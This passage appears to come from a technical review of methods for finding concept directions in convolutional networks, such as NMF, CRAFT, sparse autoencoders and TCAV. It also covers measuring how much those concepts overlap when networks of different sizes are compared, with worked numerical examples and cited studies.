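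Networks of different sizes must be compared using the same probe images, but one set of images is not enough. If a single ResNet-18 gives such different directions with two sets of photographs, an apparent effect of width could be specific to one set. It would be sensible to repeat the whole comparison with a second set to see whether the effect appears again.

### Factorising the activations

Without labels, a common approach for convolutional networks is non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF. The analyst stacks activation vectors into a table A, with one row per patch and one column per channel, and approximates it as

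A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one patch. The method minimizes the squared difference between A and UWᵀ while keeping every number in U and W zero or positive. The analyst sets the number of concepts in advance. The restriction to non-negative numbers suits activations after ReLU, and it prevents concepts from cancelling each other, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

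Two patches and two channels are enough to work through by hand.

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 1 |
| Body | 1 | 3 |

If the method can use only one concept, the best choice is to merge the head and body into a single "dog" concept with direction (1, 1) and strength 2 in both patches. This reconstructs both rows as (2, 2). All four numbers are off by 1, so the squared error is 4. The squares of the original numbers add up to 20, so the error is 20% of the total.

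If the method is applied to the same network but may use two concepts, it can represent the head as (3, 1) and the body as (1, 3) and reconstruct the table perfectly. The analyst can then fit a new patch by keeping these directions fixed and solving only for the strengths. For instance, a patch with the values (5, 3) is 1.5 times the head plus 0.5 times the body.

Instead of the two concepts above, the method could choose (1, 0) and (0, 1), the channels themselves, and describe the head as 3 of the first and 1 of the second. This solution is equally exact and also non-negative. The two directions have a cosine of 0.6 in the first solution and are at right angles in the second, so an analyst could report substantial overlap or none, with zero reconstruction error either way. More patches narrow the choice, since every patch must be a sum of the concepts, but Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022)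 point out in *CRAFT* that the factorisation is generally not unique. The usual algorithms also guarantee only a local optimum, so different random starts can give different concepts.

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, saw similar merging and separation in real photographs, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-19. In a set of elephant pictures, a single concept covered the whole animal. With three concepts, the legs had their own, but the head and back shared one. With four, the head also had its own. More concepts were not always better. In pictures of motorbikes, two of three concepts covered the top and bottom halves of wheels, and people, who were in 60% of the pictures, got their own concept only when the number rose to four.

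Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, turned this kind of factorisation into a method called ICE. They take the images of one class and make each position's activation vector in the last grid a row of the matrix, which gives 49 rows per image for a standard ResNet-50. Because the factorisation is reversible, they can feed the reconstructed activations into the rest of the network and measure how often the prediction stays the same, which they call fidelity.

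They tested 5 to 50 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fidelity rose with the number of concepts, and with about 30 or more, using the reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2–5%. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation and allows negative numbers, had somewhat higher fidelity than NMF, but the NMF concepts were more interpretable in experiments with people. When the analyst asks for more concepts, PCA keeps its earlier directions, while NMF recomputes all of its concepts. The "head" concept from an NMF run with 10 concepts may therefore have no exact counterpart in a run with 15.

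### Crops and earlier layers

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, uses crops instead of grid positions. For one class, such as "parachute", it has five steps:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut crops from them, resize each to the normal input size and run it through the network.
3. Average each channel over the grid, so that every crop becomes one row of A.
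4. Factorise A into U and W.
5. For a new image, keep W fixed and find the non-negative strengths that fit best.

Nothing outside a crop can affect its result. A grid position over a dog's head also reflects some of the neck and shoulder, whereas a tight crop contains only the head. But the enlarged head may be bigger than most heads in the training data, and a crop large enough to show the whole dog will mix head and body however well the network separates them. Crop size is therefore another setting to keep constant. Step 1 also needs changing when comparing networks of different sizes, because a small and a large network will assign different images to the class. Using only images that all the networks assign to the class would solve this.

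CRAFT can also extract concepts from earlier layers. Fel and colleagues argue that a classifier gradually blends the concepts of a class as it approaches the output, because only the class matters there. If a concept from a late layer is hard to understand, they take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest, run these through an earlier part of the network and factorise again. A merged concept for "dog" in the last stage might then split into a head and a body in the stage before.

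They tested this on 73 volunteers, about half of them machine learning experts. Participants saw five crops and had to pick the one that came from a different concept. Experts were right 74.8% of the time with sub-concepts and 70.2% with the original concepts, while non-experts were right 67.0% and 61.1% of the time. Only the improvement for non-experts was statistically significant. When participants were asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

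If networks often blend concepts towards the output, a merged concept in the last stage is weak evidence that the network never represents the parts separately. A deeper network also has more layers in which to blend concepts, so comparing only the last layers could make depth look like a cause of entanglement even when the parts are still separate a few layers earlier.

### Whether people find learned concepts clearer than channels

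Extracting concepts would be hard to justify if single channels were just as easy to understand. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared channels with learned concepts in experiments with 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a channel or a learned concept, nine contrasting images, and two further images. Participants had to pick which of the two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

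The researchers selected 80 channels per network. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to learn ten concepts from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the concept that was most often the strongest. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by using category alone, for example by ruling out monkeys, so the later experiments used contrasting images from matching categories.

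| Network and contrasting images | Single channels (% correct) | Learned concepts (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any category | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50, matching categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, matching categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Learned concepts were more interpretable than single channels in every comparison. They were also clearer in deeper layers, while single channels showed no reliable trend with depth. ResNet-50 scored 3.6 percentage points higher than VGG16 when interpretability was measured on learned concepts, a significant difference, but the two networks scored about the same on single channels. Comparing networks of different sizes only by their channels could therefore miss a real difference.

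This is not evidence about size, since the two networks have different designs. ResNet-50 has more layers and VGG16 has more parameters, so it isn't clear which is larger. The proposed explanation, that ResNet-50 has more superposition, is also open to doubt. Colin and colleagues base it on how closely the learned concepts align with single channels, which they score at 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. But concepts can spread over many channels even when there are enough channels for all of them, as the head and body did in the two-channel sketch.

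### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can search for thousands of concepts, whereas NMF studies usually extract a few dozen at most. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and rebuilds x as W₂z + b₂. Each entry of z is the strength of one concept, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the average size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them towards zero.

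Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, then applied a sparse autoencoder to it. The network's final grid has 768 channels at each of 49 positions, and the autoencoder could represent up to 8,192 concepts. Its reconstruction captured 99.8% of the variation in activations from new images.

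The concepts matched aircraft parts less neatly than this figure might suggest. Sharma looked closely at eight that seemed interpretable. One responded mostly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and all of its 50 strongest patches came from Boeing 737s. Another responded to the rear landing gear of the Dash 8 and parts of the fuselage. Two others responded to windows, one on business jets and one on airliners. So what people would call a single part was split across several concepts, and some of these concepts also included neighbouring parts. Removing one concept everywhere in the image never changed the predicted class, which suggests that the network's evidence is spread over several concepts.

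Colin and colleagues prefer NMF for networks with ReLU. A sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which can't exist on their own in activations that are never negative, and its results depend more on training settings. One such setting is the number of concepts. An autoencoder with 8,192 concepts has 16 per channel in a layer of 512 channels but 4 in a layer of 2,048. Keeping the ratio constant would give the wider network four times as many concepts, which could split parts that the narrower one leaves whole.

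The standard quality scores don't show which setting is right. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model read captions of image patches, guess what a concept stood for, and predict how strongly it would respond to other patches. The resulting score, which they checked in a user study, did not correlate with reconstruction quality, sparsity or the other usual scores, and these did not correlate with each other either. The networks were transformers, so the result may not fully apply to convolutional networks, but Sharma's landing gear example suggests the same thing.

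### Concepts with several dimensions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) allows a concept to be a subspace spanned by several directions, whereas the methods described so far use a single direction for each concept. "Wheel" might include one direction for spokes, another for tyres and more for different viewing angles. MCD finds these subspaces by expressing each activation vector as a combination of a few others. It clusters vectors that help to rebuild each other, then uses PCA to find the main directions within each cluster.

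They also measure how much of the network's decision the concepts cover. For each class, the last layer has a vector of weights w that turns the averaged channels into a score. If w⊥ is the part of w that lies outside all the concepts, the completeness is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

A completeness of 1 means that the concepts cover everything the last layer uses for that class. In a ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach 0.5, each with about 44 dimensions, while PCA needed 147 single directions. MCD's explanation is shorter, but a 44-dimensional subspace can contain many distinct patterns, so five MCD concepts are not comparable to five NMF concepts.

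Vielhaben and colleagues also tried forcing the concepts to be at right angles. In an example picture of a golden retriever, the perpendicular versions failed to distinguish the head from the fur, while ordinary MCD separated them. Related but distinct concepts, such as a head and a body, may need directions that aren't perpendicular, so requiring right angles can merge them.

Their most useful result for a study of size compares two networks of the same size. Both were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with the original recipe and the other with a newer recipe that included a different loss. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", completeness was 0.89 for the original recipe and 0.49 for the newer one. Across ten classes, 30 concepts from the newer network covered less than 3 concepts from the original did. The paper describes the original network's concepts as narrower in one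 passage and broader in another, so the completeness figures are safer evidence. They show that the training recipe alone can change the number of concepts an analyst needs by a factor of more than ten. If the newer network had also been wider, this difference could have been mistaken for an effect of width.

### Matching the networks before counting merged concepts

Extracting the same number of concepts from every network and counting how many are merged can go wrong, as adding grass to the hand-worked example shows. Suppose two networks represent the head as (3, 1, 0) and the body as (1, 3, 0), as before, with a third channel for grass. A grass patch gives (0, 0, 1) in one network and (0, 0, 3) in the other. The table shows the best factorisation of these three patches for each network, with the error as a share of the total sum of squares.

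| Concepts allowed | Weak grass response | Strong grass response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head and body merged, grass missing (24%) | Head and body merged, grass missing (45%) |
| 2 | Head and body separate, grass missing (5%) | Head and body merged, grass separate (14%) |
| 3 | All separate (0%) | All separate (0%) |

The networks differ only in how strongly they respond to grass, but extracting two concepts from each makes them appear to differ in whether they separate heads from bodies. Extracting one concept from each would merge heads and bodies in both networks, hiding any difference in how they store the two parts.

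Matching the networks on reconstruction error works better. If the analyst adds concepts until the error is below 10%, the network with the weak grass response gets two concepts and the other gets three, and both separate the head from the body. But a limit of 15% would bring the false difference back, because the other network would also stop at two. No single limit is safe, so a study should report results over a range, perhaps from 30% error down to 5%. A difference between sizes that appears at only one point in this range is probably due to the choice of limit.

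Reconstruction error should be measured as a share of each network's total, because the raw size of activations can differ between networks. Fidelity is also worth checking, because reconstruction error includes errors on grass and sky even if they don't affect how the network recognises dogs. Vielhaben and colleagues set a precedent by fixing completeness at 0.5 and letting the number of concepts vary when they compared extraction methods.

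Comparing completeness between networks of different widths requires some care. Randomly chosen subspaces with a total of 220 dimensions, about as many as five typical MCD concepts, would on average cover 43% of the weight vector in a layer with 512 channels but only 11% in one with 2,048. A narrow network can therefore reach a completeness of 0.4 with meaningless concepts. Subtracting the score of random subspaces, or at least reporting it alongside, would show how much of the coverage exceeds chance.

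If matching the error takes 40 concepts in a wider network and 20 in a narrower one, the extra concepts may split parts that the narrower network keeps whole. The study should therefore report the number of concepts alongside the numbers of merged and split concepts. NMF can also give different answers from different random starts, so each factorisation needs several runs. If head and body merge in half the runs on one network, a single run on each size can produce a difference by chance.

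## Measuring how much the concepts overlap

Once each network has its list of concept directions, the analyst needs to measure how much they overlap. Most available measures change with layer width even if the concepts are no better separated, so they can make the concepts in a wide network appear to overlap more or less than they do.

### Cosines and the orthogonality score

The usual starting point is the cosine between two directions. To summarise many pairs, Erogullari and colleagues average the cosines between one concept and all the others, ignoring their signs, and subtract the result from 1:

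O_i = 1 − (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(c_i, c_j)|

Here c_i is the direction of concept i and n is the number of concepts. This orthogonality score is 1 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 0 if they all lie along the same line.

An average can hide a large overlap between the two concepts being studied. If "dog's head" has a cosine of 0.9 with "dog's body" and is at right angles to 38 other concepts, its score is 1 − 0.9/39, or 0.98. Adding unrelated concepts to the list will raise almost any network's score. A study of heads and bodies should therefore report the cosine between the two as well as the average.

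Erogullari and colleagues separate concept directions with the penalty α‖CCᵀ − I‖². Each row of C is a concept direction of length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine between every pair, and the penalty is zero when all the directions are orthogonal. The weight α sets how much orthogonality counts relative to fitting the concepts well. On VGG16, with 40 attributes of celebrity faces, setting α between 0.0001 and 1 could produce perfectly orthogonal directions that detected the attributes slightly better on average than directions fitted separately. With much larger values of α, the directions stayed orthogonal but detected the attributes poorly.

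The separated directions also worked better for correcting a network that relied on a misleading feature. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blonde people and 0.5% of the others, so that VGG16 learned to treat timestamps as a sign of blonde hair. They also added a white box to half the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations helped only slightly on timestamped photographs and made the network much less accurate on clean ones. Subtracting the separated direction gave good accuracy on both.

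The score is more useful for comparing networks before the directions are separated than after. Forty directions fit easily into the 512 channels of VGG16's last convolutional layer, so the penalty can bring the score close to 1 even if the original directions overlapped heavily. Another option is to measure, on images not used in the fitting, how much separating the directions reduces each network's detection accuracy. It would be best to report the change for each concept, since in VGG16 "pale skin" became easier to detect after the separation and "young" became harder.

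### How much overlap to expect by chance

Random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular. The squared entries of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so with d channels they average 1/d, and the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this to set a threshold for text representations with 768 dimensions. The cosine between random directions there has a standard deviation of 0.036, so a cosine more than three standard deviations from zero, about 0.108, is unlikely to be due to chance.

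The table gives the corresponding values for two ResNet widths.

| Chance level | 512 channels | 2,048 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine of random directions | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Orthogonality score of random directions | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Average cosine of random non-negative vectors | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation of that cosine | 0.019 | 0.010 |

A wider layer gets a better orthogonality score even when the directions don't represent any concepts. Counting pairs as entangled when their cosine exceeds a fixed threshold has the same problem. Among the 780 pairs formed by 40 random directions, about 18 would have an absolute cosine above 0.1 in a layer with 512 channels, and practically none would in a layer with 2,048.

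Dividing each cosine by its chance level overcorrects. A cosine of 0.1 is 2.3 times the chance level in the narrow layer and 4.5 times in the wide one, so two concepts at the same angle would look about twice as entangled in the wider network. The chance level is useful for deciding whether an overlap is real, but the cosine is the better measure of how large it is. The Welch bound, which sets a minimum for the largest overlap among many directions, also falls with width, but it shouldn't be subtracted because the lower minimum is a real advantage of a wider layer.

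The lower half of the table applies to raw activations after ReLU, which are never negative. Two vectors whose entries are the absolute values of random draws from a bell curve have an average cosine of 2/π, or about 0.64, at any width. More generally, when the entries are independent, the expected cosine is roughly the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares, a ratio that zeros lower. The average cosine falls to 0.32 if each channel is zero half the time and to 0.13 if it is zero 80% of the time. A larger network whose channels are active less often would have lower raw cosines for this reason alone.

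Subtracting each channel's average over the probe images removes most of this effect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested cosines without this step as a way to match single channels to the concepts they represent. Adding 1 to every activation made the method fail almost completely, even though this constant carries no information. The study recommends correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting the averages. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes a drawback of this centring in text search, which is that the remaining cosines cluster near zero, so small amounts of noise can change which pair looks closest.

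Even after centring, 1/√d usually underestimates the chance level for a trained network, because its channels vary together. If λ_k is the variance along the k-th principal direction, random vectors with these variances overlap as if the layer had only (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k² dimensions. A layer with 2,048 channels might have 100 effective dimensions, which gives a chance level of 0.1. A layer with 512 channels could also have 100, in which case the wider layer would lose its expected advantage.

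The chance level also depends on the form of the activations. Some researchers join the activations from all 49 grid positions into one vector, which has 25,088 entries for 512 channels and 100,352 for 2,048. The chance levels are then 0.006 and 0.003.

To get the safest baseline, the analyst can shuffle the concept labels, fit directions to the resulting groups in the same network exactly as before, and repeat this perhaps a hundred times. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) takes a related approach for language models. It compares subspaces with random ones of the same size and finds a chance angle of 88.7 degrees, so it treats measured angles near that value as close to perpendicular.

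### When one concept's direction responds to another

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, define entanglement without comparing two directions. The direction v for concept A is entangled with concept B if

a⁺·v > a⁻·v

for every activation vector a⁺ from an image with B and every a⁻ from an image without it. In other words, A's direction works as a perfect detector of B.

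Real data will rarely meet such a strict condition, since one unusual photograph is enough to violate it. A softer measure is the share of pairs (a⁺, a⁻) for which the inequality holds. This share is 1 for full entanglement and about 0.5 for none. A meaningless direction averages 0.5 at any network width, but estimating the spread around that average still requires random directions.

The definition can hold in only one direction. Suppose a head raises channels 1 and 2 by 1 each, while a body raises only channel 1. If channel 1 is used to detect bodies and channel 2 to detect heads, every head sets off the body detector, but no body sets off the head detector. The cosine between the two detectors is 0, so it doesn't reveal this overlap.

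Nicolson and colleagues tested how associations in the data affect overlap using generated images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained the same small network, with six convolutional layers of 64 channels each, on three versions of the data:

- With every combination of colour, shape and texture equally likely, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association.
- When triangles were the only red shapes but could also have other colours, the cosine was slightly positive.
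- When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the cosine was nearly as high as between two directions fitted separately for the same concept.

The three networks had the same design, so changing the data alone can move this measure across most of its range. In the last version, the images chosen to represent "red" and those chosen to represent "triangle" all showed red triangles. The two directions would therefore be alike in any network, so the last result does not show that this network had merged the concepts.

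The directions for concepts that exclude each other had negative cosines. For example, the direction for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". An orthogonality score ignores signs, so it counts these negative cosines as overlap, though they may only reflect that one object can't have two colours. The effect is smaller when there are more alternatives. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that three vectors of similar length that roughly cancel out form angles near 120 degrees, a cosine of about −0.5. With six evenly spaced alternatives, the cosine would be −0.2.

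Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines with six colours than with three, and they suggest that the number of concepts is the reason. This is plausible, but the network for six colours also had 128 channels in its last three layers instead of 64. Judging from these two networks alone, the extra channels could also be the reason.

Their method of comparing directions is worth copying. They fitted 30 directions for each concept, each with a different random set of negative images, and averaged the cosines between directions from different sets. This also gives the cosine of a concept with itself, which shows how noisy the directions are. If repeated directions for "head" have an average cosine of only 0.5, as do those for "body", a true cosine of 0.6 between the two concepts will appear as about 0.3. Dividing by 0.5 recovers the true value if the noise in the two directions is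 independent. Without this correction, a wide network can seem less entangled just because its directions are harder to fit.

Comparing the directions of two concepts works only if their negative images differ. In a ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise melanoma, the direction for "regular vascular structures" was closest to the one for "irregular vascular structures" when the negatives for both were images without vascular structures. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. The researchers think the shared negatives made the opposite concepts look alike.

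### Writing directions and reading directions

A cosine also depends on which kind of direction the analyst compares. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish between the direction a network uses to write a concept into its activations and the direction that reads it out again. They model an activation vector as

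x = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + unrelated variation + constant

where α_i is the strength of concept i and s_i is its writing direction. The reading direction w_i recovers α_i from x. To do so, it must have a dot product of 1 with s_i and 0 with everything else.

Suppose the writing directions are (1, 0) for the head and (0.6, 0.8) for the body. Their cosine is 0.6. The reading direction for the head must be orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8), which gives (1, −0.75), and the one for the body must be orthogonal to (1, 0), which gives (0, 1.25). At a position with a head of strength 2 and a body of strength 1, the activation vector is (2.6, 0.8). Its dot products with the reading directions are 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 for the head and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 for the body, which match the original strengths.

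The cosine between the reading directions for heads and bodies is −0.6. Analysts studying the same network could therefore correctly report that the two concepts have similar directions or partly opposed ones, depending on which kind of direction they measure.

Ignoring the sign of the cosine fixes this for two concepts but not for more. If 40 writing directions all have cosines of 0.6 with each other, their reading directions have cosines of only −0.025. An orthogonality score would be 0.4 for the writing directions and 0.975 for the reading directions. A comparison between networks therefore has to use the same kind of direction throughout, but published figures often use different kinds. Erogullari and colleagues start from writing directions, while Nicolson and colleagues use classifier weights, which are closer to reading directions. NMF concepts are writing directions, because the method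 rebuilds activations from them.

In the example, both reading directions have a length of 1.25, so they amplify random noise in the activations by 25% compared with perpendicular concepts. At a cosine of 0.9, the noise would be 2.3 times as large as with perpendicular concepts. This amplification factor has a clearer meaning than the angle, and an analyst can calculate it for any linearly independent set of writing directions.

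The two directions answer different questions, as Doumanoglou and colleagues point out. The reading direction shows where in an image a concept is present. The writing direction shows what changing the concept would do to the activations, and so to the prediction. To estimate it, they give the formula

ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z)

where z is the reading, or the known strength of the concept. This is easy to calculate, but it attributes everything that rises and falls with the concept to the concept itself.

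### Concepts that appear together

Suppose a network represents heads and bodies along perpendicular directions, s_head and s_body, and their strengths have equal variance and a correlation of r across the probe images. The formula then gives s_head + r·s_body for the head and s_body + r·s_head for the body. The cosine between these estimates is 2r/(1 + r²).

| Correlation in the probe images | Apparent cosine |
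|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

Even a modest correlation produces a large apparent overlap that does not come from the network. Erogullari and colleagues fit their initial directions in an equivalent way, so this could account for much of the overlap between concepts such as "smiling" and "mouth slightly open". Because their images contain the same associations in training and in probing, it is impossible to tell how much of the overlap the networks had learned.

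*ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that methods which analyse one concept at a time cannot separate that concept's contribution from those of correlated concepts. Fitting all the concepts together helps separate them. In the example above, regressing the activations on the head and body labels at once gives perpendicular directions. But at a correlation of 0.9, the variance of these estimates is about five times what it would be without the correlation, so precise estimates require many more images.

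A more direct solution is to balance the probe images. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 700 might show both a dog's head and its body, 150 only the head, 50 only the body and 100 neither. The formula then gives an apparent cosine of 0.70 for a network that stores the two concepts at right angles. Taking 50 photographs from each group removes the correlation and brings the expected cosine to 0, but leaves only 200 photographs.

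Editing photographs can supply the missing combinations of concepts, such as a body without a visible head. If the analyst covers the head in a photograph and subtracts the new activations from the original ones, the body's contribution mostly cancels out because the body is the same in both images. The network may also respond to the covering patch, so covering an equal area of background is a useful control.

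Balanced images remove the error in the measurement, but not any entanglement the network learned from its training data. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, measured this with ResNet-18 networks trained to name the shapes in generated pictures. They varied how often two shapes appeared together in training, then tested the networks on pictures in which all six shapes appeared independently of one another.

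For a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations with less training data. When the two always appeared together, accuracy was 99.5% on the torus but only 43.1% on the icosphere. The networks had apparently learned to detect the torus and predict both shapes. With cubes and spheres, accuracy fell for both shapes, to 66.1% for cubes and 78.4% for spheres.

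A test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal the problem, since the torus was a good clue there too. Editing real pictures revealed such problems. In a network for German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 1 from a sign barely changed the prediction for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both.

The networks trained by Heidemann and colleagues had 512 channels in their last stage and only six shapes to represent, so a shortage of channels cannot explain the entanglement. At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to training pictures with only one of the two correlated shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%, without any change in network size. These networks were trained to predict the concepts themselves, and an ordinary classifier might respond differently. Even so, comparing networks of different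 sizes requires training them all on the same images and probing them with balanced images.

### Comparing patterns and regions

Several measures from 2026 compare whole sets of activations instead of single directions. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, applied one to ResNet-50 and the narrower MobileNetV2. They averaged the activation vectors of 100 images of a class and divided by the total, so that the entries added up to 1. They then compared this "blueprint" Q with the pattern P of a single image using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

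D(P‖Q) = Σ_k P_k log(P_k / Q_k)

The divergence is 0 when the two patterns match. With two channels, a pattern of (0.5, 0.5) and a blueprint of (0.9, 0.1) give a divergence of 0.51. Doubling every activation in the image would not change this value, since it depends only on the relative sizes of the activations.

In both networks, images of cats, dogs and cars were closest to the blueprint of their own class, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars. Images of rangoli (a South Asian decorative art) and microscope images, neither of which is an ImageNet class, produced much less consistent patterns. Street photographs from Turkey differed measurably from a blueprint of Indian streets, but images of standing cats did not differ from a blueprint of sleeping cats.

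The agreement between the two networks is some reason to trust the measure, but we can learn little from it about the effect of width because the networks differ in their whole design. Ponde and colleagues describe their results as indicative because they used only 100 images per class and a few networks. They also averaged over each image and compared classes, so the results can't show whether either network separates a dog's head from its body.

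For language models, the same researchers divide the average distance between classes by the average distance within them, so that 1 means no separation. This ratio has its own bias when used to compare networks of different widths. Suppose the averages of two classes are 20 units apart and every channel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio for straight-line distance is 1.18 with 512 channels and 1.05 with 2,048, even though a reading direction along the line between the averages would separate the classes equally well in both.

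*Capsule Lens*, by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), measures the region that a concept's activation vectors occupy. A capsule has a central axis, a maximum angle from that axis, and a minimum and maximum vector length. The researchers fitted one to 50 images of each concept and tested it on 50 others. Coverage is the share of new images with the concept that fall inside the capsule. The disentanglement score is

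ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)

where ρ⁺ is the coverage and ρ⁻ is the share of images without the concept that also fall inside. A score of 0.5 means that the capsule cannot tell them apart.

For 1,000 visual concepts, the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 had an average coverage of 0.941 but a disentanglement score of only 0.551. At those values, about 77% of images without a concept also fall inside that concept's capsule. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 had a disentanglement score of 0.533, and the visual parts of two other models scored between 0.503 and 0.530. Groups of related words in a language model scored much higher, at 0.786.

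The CLIP scores are not evidence that larger networks are more entangled, because the two encoders also divide images into patches of different sizes, and the scores are averages over 13 layers in one and 25 in the other, even though disentanglement rose sharply towards the end of several image encoders. All the models are transformers, so there are no results for convolutional networks.

The low scores may also be due more to the capsules than to the models. The most extreme of the 50 images sets each boundary, so one unusual photograph can make the capsule much wider. The method does not subtract the average activation, so anything that all images share will pull the axes together. Tang and colleagues found two separate clusters for "stripes", and a single capsule has to cover both clusters and everything between them. Anyone applying the method to ResNets would at least need to use the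 same number of images for each network, because coverage rose from 0.878 with 25 images to 0.971 with 100.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses a boundary that depends less on outliers. Working with an image generator, it counts how many of a concept's activation vectors lie within a threshold distance of one from a neighbouring concept. The threshold is the median distance between two vectors of the same concept, so it adjusts to each network without any assumption about width. Width still has some effect, because distances between noisy vectors become more uniform as independent channels are added. In a very wide layer, a small shift between two concepts can therefore move the measure from nearly complete overlap to almost none.

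## Testing whether the network uses the concepts separately

Two concepts can have similar directions and still affect a network's decisions separately. In the earlier example, the writing directions for the head, (1, 0), and the body, (0.6, 0.8), had a cosine of 0.6. But if a class's weights match the head's reading direction, (1, −0.75), a head raises the class's score and a body leaves it unchanged. Conversely, the head and body had perpendicular directions in the first two-channel sketch, but if a class uses only channel 1, its score doesn't distinguish them. The effect of an overlap depends on the later layers, so the analyst has to change a concept and see how the output changes.

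### The TCAV score

TCAV measures how a small change along a concept direction would affect a class score. For an image with activations a, the sensitivity of class k to a concept with direction v is

S = ∇h_k(a)·v

where h_k is the part of the network that turns these activations into the score for class k, and ∇h_k lists how fast that score rises with each channel. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If "stripes" has a score of 0.9 for "zebra", a slight push along the stripes direction would raise the zebra score in 90% of the zebra photographs.

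The direction depends on the negative examples, so analysts fit many directions with different negatives and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) fitted 30 directions per concept and tested at the 5% level. If 30 scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 0.1/(0.2/√30) = 2.7, above the 2.05 needed for significance. With a standard deviation of 0.4, t is only 1.4.

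A TCAV score can be significant even when the effect is tiny, because TCAV counts only the sign of S. This is most limiting at the end of a ResNet, where a single linear layer turns the averaged channels into class scores. There, ∇h_k is the same list of weights for every image, so S is also the same, and Aslam and colleagues prove that the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The value of S is more useful at this layer because it at least shows how strong the effect is.

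They also found that much of the instability in TCAV scores comes from how analysts fit the direction. The usual classifier, a support vector machine, depends mostly on the examples closest to its boundary, which change with each set of negatives. The covariance formula for writing directions is more stable because, with yes/no labels, it gives the direction from the average negative example to the average positive one. In ResNet-50, using this formula reduced the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.134 to 0.047 on ImageNet and from 0.268 to 0.111 on photographs of skin lesions. It made almost no difference on synthetic shapes (0.120 and 0.123).

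A steady score can still be misleading. In one test, networks had to tell blonde people from others in photographs where 99.35% of the blonde people wore no necktie. With the covariance formula, "necktie" had a score of exactly 1 for "not blonde" at all 15 layers tested across ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3. Aslam and colleagues take this as a sign that the formula found the right direction. But wearing a necktie is also correlated with being a man, and the formula mixes correlated concepts. If heads and bodies have a correlation of 0.2, for example, its direction for the body is s_body + 0.2 s_head. The class that ignores bodies then has a sensitivity of 0.2 to this direction, so its TCAV score for "body" is 1.

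TCAV scores also depend on the layer tested. Aslam and colleagues measured agreement between layers as 1 minus the average difference in TCAV score. For stripes and several animal classes in an ImageNet ResNet-50, agreement with the averaged final layer was 1.000 in the last block, 0.662 one block earlier and 0.244 four blocks before the last. The perfect agreement follows from algebra, because only averaging and a linear layer separate the last block from the class scores, and neither changes a difference between averages. Agreement across layers on ImageNet was higher with the support vector machine, but it also fell to 0.443. A comparison of network sizes that uses only final-layer scores could therefore miss differences in earlier stages.

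### Removing concepts in order of importance

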